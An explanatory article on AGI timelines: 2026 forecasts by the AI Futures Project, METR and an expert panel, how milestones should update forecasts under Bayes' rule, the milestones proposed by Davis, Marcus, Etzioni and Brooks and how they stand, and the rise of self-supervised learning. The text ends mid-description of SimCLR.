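# Which AI milestones should shorten AGI timelines, and how they are chosen

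## What is an AGI timeline, and when should a milestone shorten it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive or economically valuable work. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers, companies and forecasters set different thresholds. An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, with some probability on each year and usually a little on never. People tend to quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Shortening a timeline means moving probability towards earlier dates. The passing of time alone does not shorten it, so a forecaster whose median is 2035 in both 2026 and 2027 does not have a shorter timeline just because 2035 is a year closer.

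A milestone is a specified achievement by an AI system that someone treats as evidence of how near AGI is, such as winning at chess, learning from unlabelled text, or doing a programmer's job. Many milestones are scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks are proxies, which are easily measured tasks that stand in for an ability that is hard to measure. The bar exam, for example, is a proxy for the ability to practise law. It works fairly well for people because those who can pass it mostly have the other skills a lawyer needs, but a computer program may pass without having those skills.

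### How far apart timelines are in 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their coding and then their research. The group forecasts dates for two main milestones. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by AGI. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's new median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In January, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland,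 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had given AGI medians of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland, so the April medians work out at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, shortened these timelines slightly again. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own numbers for the first time, gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. According to a reader who went through the charts on the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo's new median for AGI was November 2028.

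The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives much later dates. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047. These dates are easy to quote without that condition, but a forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would give AGI by 2050 a probability of only 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

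METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) falls somewhere in between. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and its paper forecasts yet another event, the automation of 99% of the work of AI research and development.

| Forecast (2026) | Event | Median or central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI coders | mid-2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
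| Lifland, April | The same | mid-2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo, April | AI equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2029 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Lifland, April | The same | about mid-2033 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Model, February | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 | METR |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
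| Experts, April–May | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI must be on sale, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. TED-AI has no price limit and need not be for sale. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. These differences all make the panel's date later. But the AI Futures bar for skill looks higher, since it requires parity with the top experts, and the group still expects AI to clear it some two decades sooner. The forecasters must therefore also disagree about how AI will develop.

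*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert had the same median forecast, about half the spread would remain.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines didn't expect it in the next 30. By those definitions, an expert who says 2050 today would fall between the two. Toner mostly avoids the term "AGI" because experts use it in such different ways.

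### How a milestone can bear on a timeline

Many AGI timelines are long because the forecaster expects some ability that AGI needs, and that present systems lack, to take decades to develop. If a system then gains that ability, the forecaster no longer needs to allow those decades for it. How far the AGI date moves depends on the remaining obstacles. Suppose AGI needs both long-term memory and good judgement about what to research, and a forecaster expects researchers, working on both at once, to deliver memory in 2032 and judgement in 2040. If memory arrives in 2028 instead, her AGI date stays at 2040 because AGI still needs judgement. Halstead worries about a similar problem with the Automated Coder. He thinks "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether AI systems reason honestly and do what people want of them) could become the bottleneck, in which case further gains in technical skill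 would bring less progress than the trend suggests.

Overcoming one obstacle can also be evidence that others will be overcome sooner. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste" (judging which research directions are worth pursuing) on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a reason to expect automated coding sooner too, because if one human-level skill is nearer than he had guessed, another probably is.

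A timeline should also shorten when an obstacle turns out to be smaller than it looked. The AI Futures forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6 at work, he cut this to one year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he now estimates, AI systems would reach the lower requirement about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months.

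When a milestone is reached can be evidence about the pace of progress, even if nobody doubted that it would be reached. In part of the April revision, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, because results had come faster than they expected. Progress also surprised the expert panel while its survey was still open. The panel was asked to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The longest on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the experts had expected by December appeared in under three weeks.

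Forecasters need to shorten their AGI timelines in response to a time-horizon result only if they think the time horizon tracks progress towards AGI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as anyone else does and still have long timelines, because they think the benchmarks are a weak proxy. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland's timeline and that of the company Mechanize. A record score is therefore a reason to shorten timelines only for forecasters who trusted the benchmark and expected a lower score.

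News about pace need not come from a new achievement at all, since people disagree even about where AI stands at present. The favourite measure of Lifland and colleagues is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies. In the simplest version of their method the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of the Automated Coder:

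months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the end. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and even 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. METR itself thought its estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A better measurement of today's uplift could therefore move the date by more than a year and a half.

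Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives human coders, is also a proxy, and one reader of the AI Futures Project objected to it for that reason. The reader argued that any speed-up multiplied by zero coders is still zero, so evidence of AI working without human coders would be better. A reply defended the measure on the grounds that AI is doing more and more of the coding and will move continuously from helping coders to replacing them. That is plausible, but it assumes that the last part of a programmer's work is not different in kind from the rest, which is the point in dispute.

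Finally, a milestone can matter as a cause. If AI can do all of an AI company's coding, research goes faster and later milestones come sooner. How much faster is one of the main disputes in the field. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) rebuilt their forecast and moved their date for full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because they now expected smaller speed-ups from AI along the way. METR's simpler model is most sensitive to how quickly the returns to better software diminish and how quickly automation spreads. In the pilot survey behind METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about hypothetical cases of accelerating AI research. METR did this because measurements of AI's research skills were accumulating while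 people still disagreed sharply about what would follow from them. An automated coder might therefore bring AGI closer by many years or by only a few. A forecaster who has already included the speed-up in her timeline has no reason to shorten it further when the speed-up starts on schedule.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this last point exact. Take a forecaster who splits the future in two: "early AGI", before some year that she picks, and "late AGI", after it or never. She gives early AGI a probability of 30%, her prior. She then names a milestone and a date. If AGI is going to be early, she thinks, there is a 0.8 probability that some system reaches the milestone by that date. If AGI is going to be late, the probability is 0.3. The rule reads:

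P(early | reached) = P(reached | early) × P(early) / P(reached)

Out of 100 possible futures, AGI is early in 30, and a system reaches the milestone in time in 24 of those (0.8 × 30). AGI is late in the other 70, and a system reaches the milestone in time in 21 of those (0.3 × 70). If the forecaster learns that a system has reached the milestone, she must be in one of these 45 futures. AGI is early in 24 of them, so her probability of early AGI rises from 30% to 24/45, or 53%.

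If the date passes without the milestone, she is in one of the other 55 futures. AGI is early in 6 of them, so her probability of early AGI falls to 6/55, or 11%.

Before the date, she thought success 45% likely and failure 55% likely. Weighting the two results accordingly gives 0.45 × 53% + 0.55 × 11%, which is exactly 30% again if the figures are not rounded. The average is unchanged because the 24 early futures with the milestone and the 6 without it are the same 30 she began with. No test can raise her probability on average. If she knew that either result would make her think early AGI more likely, she should already think it more likely. Anyone who would shorten a timeline on success must therefore lengthen it on failure, and must set the two likelihoods before the result is known.

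Strictly, this applies to probabilities, not medians, but a forecaster's successive medians give some idea of whether she follows it. Lifland and colleagues published theirs. Kokotajlo's AGI median was about 2070 in 2018 and fell to 2027 by the end of 2022. It then rose to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026, before the April shortening. Lifland shortened his in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and again in late 2024, when AI did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. In July 2025 he lengthened it by two years because of errors in the group's model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. This record does not prove the forecasts right, but it does show that both forecasters can lengthen their timelines in response to disappointing news.

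A milestone that arrives when expected should barely shorten a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives early AGI a 30% chance, and expects the milestone to be reached on time with probability 0.98 if AGI is early and 0.95 if it is late. Reaching it raises her probability of early AGI only to 31%, whereas missing it would have lowered it to 15%. This is true even if the achievement is impressive engineering and makes headlines, because she had already factored it into her timeline.

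The same event can therefore shorten one person's timeline and lengthen another's. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed that *AI 2027* described. Anyone who had taken the scenario as a firm prediction should push the date back. The scenario allowed 1.75 years between its publication and the start of 2027. At 75% of the speed, that period becomes 2.33 years, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's median was later than that, so even the slower pace was a reason for him to move his forecast earlier, though only by a month.

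The rule can't be applied to a prediction with no intermediate steps until the final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes the AI company Anthropic for making such a prediction, and gives it around a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wishes the company had also said what should happen before then.

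### Necessary steps and shared causes

Reaching a milestone that AGI requires can be very weak evidence that AGI is near, if the milestone would probably have been reached anyway with AGI far off. Suppose a forecaster gives early AGI a 30% chance, and AGI cannot be early unless a system reaches a certain milestone by a set date. The probability of reaching it is then 1 if AGI is early. If AGI is late, she still thinks the milestone is 90% likely by that date, because many people are working on it and it is useful for other things. Reaching it raises her probability of early AGI from 30% to only 32%, while missing it would lower that probability to zero.

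The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if AGI is early divided by its probability if AGI is late. For the necessary step, it is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. In the earlier example, it was 0.8/0.3, or 8/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so in that example 3 to 7 becomes 8 to 7, which is the same 53% probability as before.

Multiplying the ratios for a run of successes can mislead if the milestones are related. Suppose three milestones each have a ratio of 8/3 and are independent, meaning that once it is known whether AGI is early or late, reaching one gives no further information about the others. The forecaster then goes from 30% to 53%, then 75%, then 89%. But suppose one new method reached all three within a year. Once the method had passed the first test, it was likely to pass the second whether AGI was near or not, perhaps with probability 0.95 if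 early and 0.85 if late. The second success then raises her estimate only from 53% to 56%, and the third might add even less. The method may be an important discovery, and its breadth is also evidence, but she has to count that breadth only once.

Independence is harder to judge in real cases than in an invented example. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue, gave nearly the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident. The three methods use different data, but they all depend on the same coding systems, and the same people chose the parameters. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's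 results before he set his own uplift figures. The agreement deserves some weight, but much less than if three separate teams had reached it.

Likelihood ratios also imply that a milestone can narrow a disagreement between two forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. One commenter on the August update by Lifland and colleagues observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians had not drawn closer, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. The commenter asked which milestones they expected to resolve the difference. Lifland discussed how best to measure the gap and agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning", but did not name any milestones.

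## Which milestones did people name in advance, and why those?

Some researchers with long timelines have been more specific than Lifland about what would change their minds. The best-known lists of milestones date from 2018 to 2022, and most of the people who wrote them were arguing with people who expected AGI much sooner. By naming the abilities that AI lacked, they explained why they expected a long wait and gave the other side something to check.

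### Understanding stories and films

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, studies common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that hardly anyone has to be taught. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed him in August 2019 (*Conversation with Ernie Davis*). Davis said he would be surprised if AI reached human ability in all areas within 50 years. He said researchers did not know how to give computers common sense or how to represent the meaning of a sentence or a scene, and they had no good theory of learning. He didn't think deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, was particularly aimed at those problems. He expected the problems to take decades even after the field changed direction.

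Davis said that "startling progress" on understanding would change his timeline. When the interviewer asked what that would look like, he mentioned a paper he had written on science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. He said he would be impressed by a system that answered every question in such a dataset, or by a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it.

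These examples follow from the barriers Davis saw. A story seldom explains why someone who has lost their keys is standing outside their own front door, so a program needs common sense to answer questions about it. But Davis did not say how much sooner he would expect AGI if a program passed these tests, and one could pass them while researchers still lacked a good theory of learning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Davis, turned similar ideas into the terms of a bet. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In reply, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. He then adapted some criteria that he and Davis had just written, and predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

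- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification, or by talking to a non-expert;
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can verify.

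Musk would win if AI managed at least three of these. Marcus argued that one or two would not be enough because the G in AGI stands for "general". In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to do all three.

His main reason for doubting Musk was the "long tail" of unusual situations. Deep learning does well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are rare, and his example was a Tesla that drove into a parked jet at a mostly empty airport. An unfamiliar kitchen or a new novel poses the same problem. He also thought that intelligence has many parts that work in different ways, so success at recognising objects is weak evidence that a system can plan or read. This is why his tests are so varied.

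Marcus's tests do not match his definition of AGI very closely. A system that passed the film, novel and code tests would win the bet for Musk even if it could not cook. But few human programmers can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. And since Marcus wanted to settle whether AGI had arrived, his tests would give little warning that it was coming.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted milestones that would come earlier. In February 2020 he proposed some in *MIT Technology Review* and called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground as an early warning of bad air. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview that October, he said he had grown tired of speculation. He thought AGI was a long way off, other people said it could come in five years, and nobody could prove a negative. He hoped canaries would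 make the argument more empirical.

Etzioni rejected two popular candidates, the Turing test and victory at games such as Go. A machine passes the Turing test if the person conversing with it can't tell it from a human. Etzioni thought a machine able to pass a thorough version would already have human-level intelligence, so passing it would come too late to be a warning. His interviewer, the philosopher John Etchemendy, disagreed. He pointed out that the systems that had done well on the test were designed to fool people, for example by changing the subject. Etzioni credited the victories at games to the human engineers who had framed each problem and designed the solution.

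That objection led him to his most original canary, a program that formulates its own learning problems. In ordinary machine learning, people decide what the system should learn, label the data and define what counts as an error, leaving the computer only the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns. Etzioni compared this to baby penguins eating fish that their parents have caught and chewed. A teenager who wants to be independent, by contrast, decides to learn to drive, notices that her parking is poor and practises it. Etchemendy thought a program that formulates its own learning problems was the best canary of all.

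The others were:

- self-driving cars, but only once they drive as well as people, because driving requires life-critical decisions in an unpredictable world;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans;
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with Amazon's Alexa on a rich topic. (Alexa could not even work out what "it" referred to in a question about a trophy and a bag, a puzzle of the kind known as a Winograd schema.)

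Etzioni used the canaries to argue against worrying about superintelligence yet. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020) summarises his argument that warning signs will come before AGI and that people will then have ample time to prepare. The preparations he had in mind included robust off-switches and red lines that AI must not cross.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts appeared in the previous section, wrote a point-by-point reply. He agreed that a program able to formulate its own learning problems would be a canary, and that it probably wouldn't arrive within ten years. But he accepted it as a canary because he thought human-level AI would be very close once such a program existed, which would leave little time to prepare. He expected preparation to be difficult and perhaps to take many years. He compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic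 breaks out, on the grounds that every pandemic starts with one.

The dispute depends on whether the time between a canary and AGI would be long enough to prepare. Etzioni estimated neither that gap nor how long preparation would take. An AI doctor that could cope with any patient would already be close to AGI, so it would be a strong sign that AGI was near but would leave little time to prepare. A chatbot that could discuss a rich topic might come decades earlier, which would make it a weaker sign. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strongest against the most demanding canaries.

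Forecasters face a similar problem with a canary that is still alive. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that if the canaries did not fall, AGI would remain hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" away. This follows only if canaries fall decades before AGI. Suppose a canary will fall about five years before AGI. If it is still alive, AGI is probably at least five years away, but forecasters have no new reason to expect AGI in 100 years rather than 10.

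### The abilities of children

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once headed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, did not want tests at all. In 2018, Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set researchers four goals. They should build systems that can:

- recognise objects as well as a two-year-old;
- follow and use speech as well as a four-year-old;
- handle things as deftly as a six-year-old;
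- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old.

Brooks gave examples of each ability. A two-year-old can recognise a chair of a shape she has never seen and decide that a rock will do as a seat. After seeing one drawing or toy of a giraffe, she will recognise giraffes in any form. A four-year-old can follow a conversation among several people, including the interruptions and unfinished sentences. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat. For eight-year-olds, he used the false-belief task, in which a child watches someone see a toy elephant in box A and leave the room. An experimenter then moves the elephant to box B, and the child has to realise that the person who left will look in box A.

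He set no pass mark because he thought competitions encourage researchers to think alike and game the rules. He recalled that unintelligent chatbots had won Turing-test tournaments. He wanted to measure competence, meaning general ability in an area, rather than performance on a particular task. The judges would be informed people who had spent a long time with both the AI system and children of the right age. This makes the goals hard to game, but two informed people can disagree about whether a system has reached them. For example, a chatbot that correctly answers a written false-belief question might satisfy one judge and not the other.

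Brooks also expected less to follow from his milestones than Etzioni did from his canaries. He considered the four abilities crucial for AGI, but thought a system with all of them would still be only a small part of the way there. Someone who shared that view would shorten their timeline only modestly when a robot first tied a shoelace.

### Turning objections into milestones

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, also from 2019, lists other people's arguments. The group used "current methods" to mean techniques that were already known and needed no qualitatively new ideas, and "human-level AI" to mean machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They started with well-known critics, searched for more and asked colleagues for suggestions. They included any argument they found plausible or believed other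 researchers took seriously, and did not judge which were strongest.

Eight of the arguments concern the methods themselves. Two are general: intelligence may need innate knowledge that nobody can feasibly build in, and training to human level may need more data than anyone can obtain. Each of the other six names an ability that is hard to engineer:

- building causal models of the world;
- combining known concepts in systematic ways;
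- learning abstract rules;
- handling hierarchical structure, such as the grammar of a sentence;
- transferring lessons from one task to another;
- using common sense.

Three further arguments come from history. Tasks that researchers had specified decades earlier, such as skilled use of a robot arm, remained unsolved. Earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and some scientific problems take centuries to solve.

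Kokotajlo suggested turning these objections into warning signs. If someone says that current methods can't produce good causal models, an AI system that builds them should be a sign that AGI is nearer. Finding milestones this way takes little effort, and it has the advantage that critics chose the obstacles before anyone knew whether AI would overcome them.

Turning objections into milestones has limits. As AI Impacts noted, each objection about an ability combines two claims, that human-level intelligence requires the ability and that current methods can't supply it. A success refutes only the second claim, and as the previous section showed, reaching a necessary step can be weak evidence that AGI is near. Critics who relied on that objection have the most reason to shorten their timelines. Some objections also can't be turned into useful milestones. For example, the failure of past predictions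 would stop being an objection only once a prediction of human-level AI had come true.

### Where the milestones stand in late 2026

Brooks and Marcus still publish verdicts of their own. Both are long-standing sceptics with predictions to defend, so their verdicts need some care.

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, summer 2026) reports that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, ran its service in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. The cars have no driver inside, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in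 December 2025, when stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. Waymo explained that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from a human and the requests had piled up. Waymo has approached but not met Etzioni's milestone of human-level driving, since human drivers can cross a dark junction without asking for help.

Robots are much further from the milestones. Brooks knew of no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet, and no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands until after 2036. His view carries some weight because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus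 expected home robots to be "all demo and very little product" that year, which is relevant to his cooking test.

The evidence on Marcus's other four tests is thinner. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes a remark he made in September 2026 about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in a later bet. Marcus and Brundage drew those tasks from his earlier essays in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and they include close versions of the film, novel, code and proof tests. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and his remark is not a ruling by its judges. Some of Astra's mathematical results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. That is real progress towards the proof test, although Marcus asked for a system that could convert arbitrary proofs from the literature.

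Etzioni's favourite canary, AI formulating learning problems, is harder to judge. The preliminary P-Zero Research results that Halstead cited in August 2026 count towards it, because research taste is a large part of formulating a learning problem, but people had set the tasks.

| Author and date | Milestone | Standing in late 2026 | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2019 | Answer all of a set of science questions easy for people and hard for computers | Unsettled | Not reached in August 2019 (AI Impacts) |
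| Davis, 2019; Marcus, 2022 | Answer questions about a story, novel or film | Disputed | Marcus's remark, September 2026 |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Formulate its own learning problems | Partly reached | Halstead, August 2026 |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Drive as well as a person | Partly reached | Brooks, summer 2026 |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Do a doctor's whole job | Unsettled | Not reached in October 2020 (Stanford HAI) |
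| Etzioni, 2020 | Hold a substantive conversation | Reached as worded | ChatGPT, November 2022, and its successors |
| Brooks, 2018 | Recognise objects like a two-year-old and understand language like a four-year-old | Disputed | No agreed test (Brooks, 2018) |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterity of a six-year-old | Not reached | Brooks, January 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Not reached, in his view | Brooks, summer 2026, still puts a robot with even a six-year-old's understanding of people after 2050 |
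| Marcus, 2022 | Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not reached | Brooks, summer 2026 |
| Marcus, 2022 | Write long bug-free programs; formalise arbitrary proofs | Disputed | Marcus's remark, September 2026 |

The verdicts on the science questions and on AI doctors are six or seven years old, and AI has improved too much since then for them to be a good guide to the present. Etzioni might also deny that AI's ability to converse demonstrates what he wanted it to. In 2020 he said that GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote fluent text but didn't understand a single sentence the way a ten-year-old would.

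### Why these milestones?

Most of these milestones were things the author's own field found hard at the time. Davis studied common sense and asked for a program that could follow a story. Etzioni's most original canary concerned machine learning, his field for decades, although his canaries about cars and doctors were further from his own work. The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, from about 2005, already gave Brooks's goals as the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler, so two of his four milestones had hardly changed in 13 years.

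This is reasonable because specialists know which demonstrations in their field are shallow. Brooks, for example, can spot a robot that works only on a film set. But a field's hardest problem may not be one that AGI has to solve, or the last one it has to solve. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so AGI could arrive under that definition while robots still struggle to tie shoelaces. A forecaster who uses it therefore has little reason to expect a long wait just because robot hands are clumsy.

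The lists also overlap because their authors read and worked with one another. Marcus adapted his tests from work with Davis. Brooks drew on both of them, and Etzioni named Brooks as an ally against fears of superintelligence. AI Impacts cites Marcus, alone or with others, for all eight arguments about current methods on its list. So a forecaster who finds common sense on several of these lists should not count each list as a separate expert opinion.

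## What happened to the milestone of learning from unstructured data?

Davis, Etzioni and Brooks mostly named things a machine should be able to do. Other researchers were waiting for machines to learn from unstructured data, meaning text, images, sound or video that nobody has labelled or arranged. One of them, Alex Irpan, has given his AGI forecasts as of 2015, 2020 and 2024, so we can see how much his timeline changed when machines began to learn this way.

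### Why labels looked like the limit

Most of the successful AI systems of about 2015 used supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. To train a program to recognise dogs, for example, people had to mark which of thousands of photographs had dogs in them. Children need much less instruction. Their parents name some objects, but babies learn without being told that a toy still exists after it rolls under the sofa.

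Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook (now Meta), thought this difference explained why machines lacked common sense. He made the case in *Predictive Learning*, a talk at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2016. According to the abstract, almost all the leading systems relied on human-curated labels, and the challenge of the next several years was to let machines learn from raw images, videos and text.

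People remember the talk for LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake. Synced (2019) reports that he said most of the cake is unsupervised learning, which needs no human-supplied answers. Supervised learning is only the icing, and reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, is the cherry.

The proportions come from a rough count of how much information each method gives the learner. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated a few bits for some attempts in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per example in supervised learning, and millions of bits per example in unsupervised learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a label that picks one of 1,000 equally likely categories carries log₂ 1,000 bits, or almost 10. A short video clip contains millions of bits, and a system that tries to predict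 the clip can check its prediction against all of them.

LeCun also borrowed an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections that change as we learn, but a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. To set all those connections from experience, a person would need around 100,000 pieces of information per second, and only the senses provide that much.

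This argument assumes that experience, rather than genes, sets most of the connections. It also treats all information as equally useful. Most of the bits in a film of a tree describe individual leaves, and a system could get much better at predicting leaves without learning anything about gravity. LeCun himself warned on his slides that the bits in video were unreliable.

If LeCun was broadly right, though, the supply of human labellers would limit progress until someone found a way to do without them. In 2019 he renamed the main part of the cake "self-supervised learning", and he used the new name in his slides that October (LeCun, 2019). In this form of unsupervised learning, a system predicts hidden parts of its data from the rest.

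### Predicting the next word

The method worked first, and best, on text. A language model reads the beginning of a passage and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then checks which token came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. It repeats this for billions of words. Nobody has to label the text because the passage already contains the correct next token.

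The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a passage in which the model predicts T words, it is:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. Suppose the passage is "The cat chased the mouse" and the model has read the first two words. It gives "chased" a probability of 0.125, then "the" 0.5, then "mouse" 0.25. The losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. If training raises the probability of "mouse" to 0.5, its loss falls to 1 bit and the average falls to 1.67 bits.

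A model can first improve its predictions by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other. After that it needs grammar, and then facts, since it can't reliably predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" without knowing the answer. Being able to add helps it predict the total at the bottom of a restaurant bill. The model has to learn more and more to keep reducing the loss, even though the objective stays the same.

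Predicting words in order also avoids a problem that LeCun described in a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Many language systems of the time learned by filling in gaps, and they filled each gap independently. Suppose such a system is given "The ___ chased the ___ across the savannah", and rates lion and cheetah equally likely for the first gap and buffalo and gazelle equally likely for the second. It then gives a cheetah chasing a buffalo a probability of 25%, although cheetahs seldom attack anything so large. A model that predicts the words in order can use the first animal to predict the second, so it can make "buffalo" much less likely after "cheetah".

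### Learning from images without labels

A photograph has no next word, so researchers had to find other questions that the image itself could answer. Contrastive learning asks whether two pictures came from the same photograph. SimCLR, a well-known version from Google in 2020, works roughly like this:

1. A program takes a photograph and makes two altered copies, for example by cropping one and changing the colours of the other.
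2. A neural network turns each copy into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. Training makes the two vectors more similar to each other and less similar to the vectors of other photographs.

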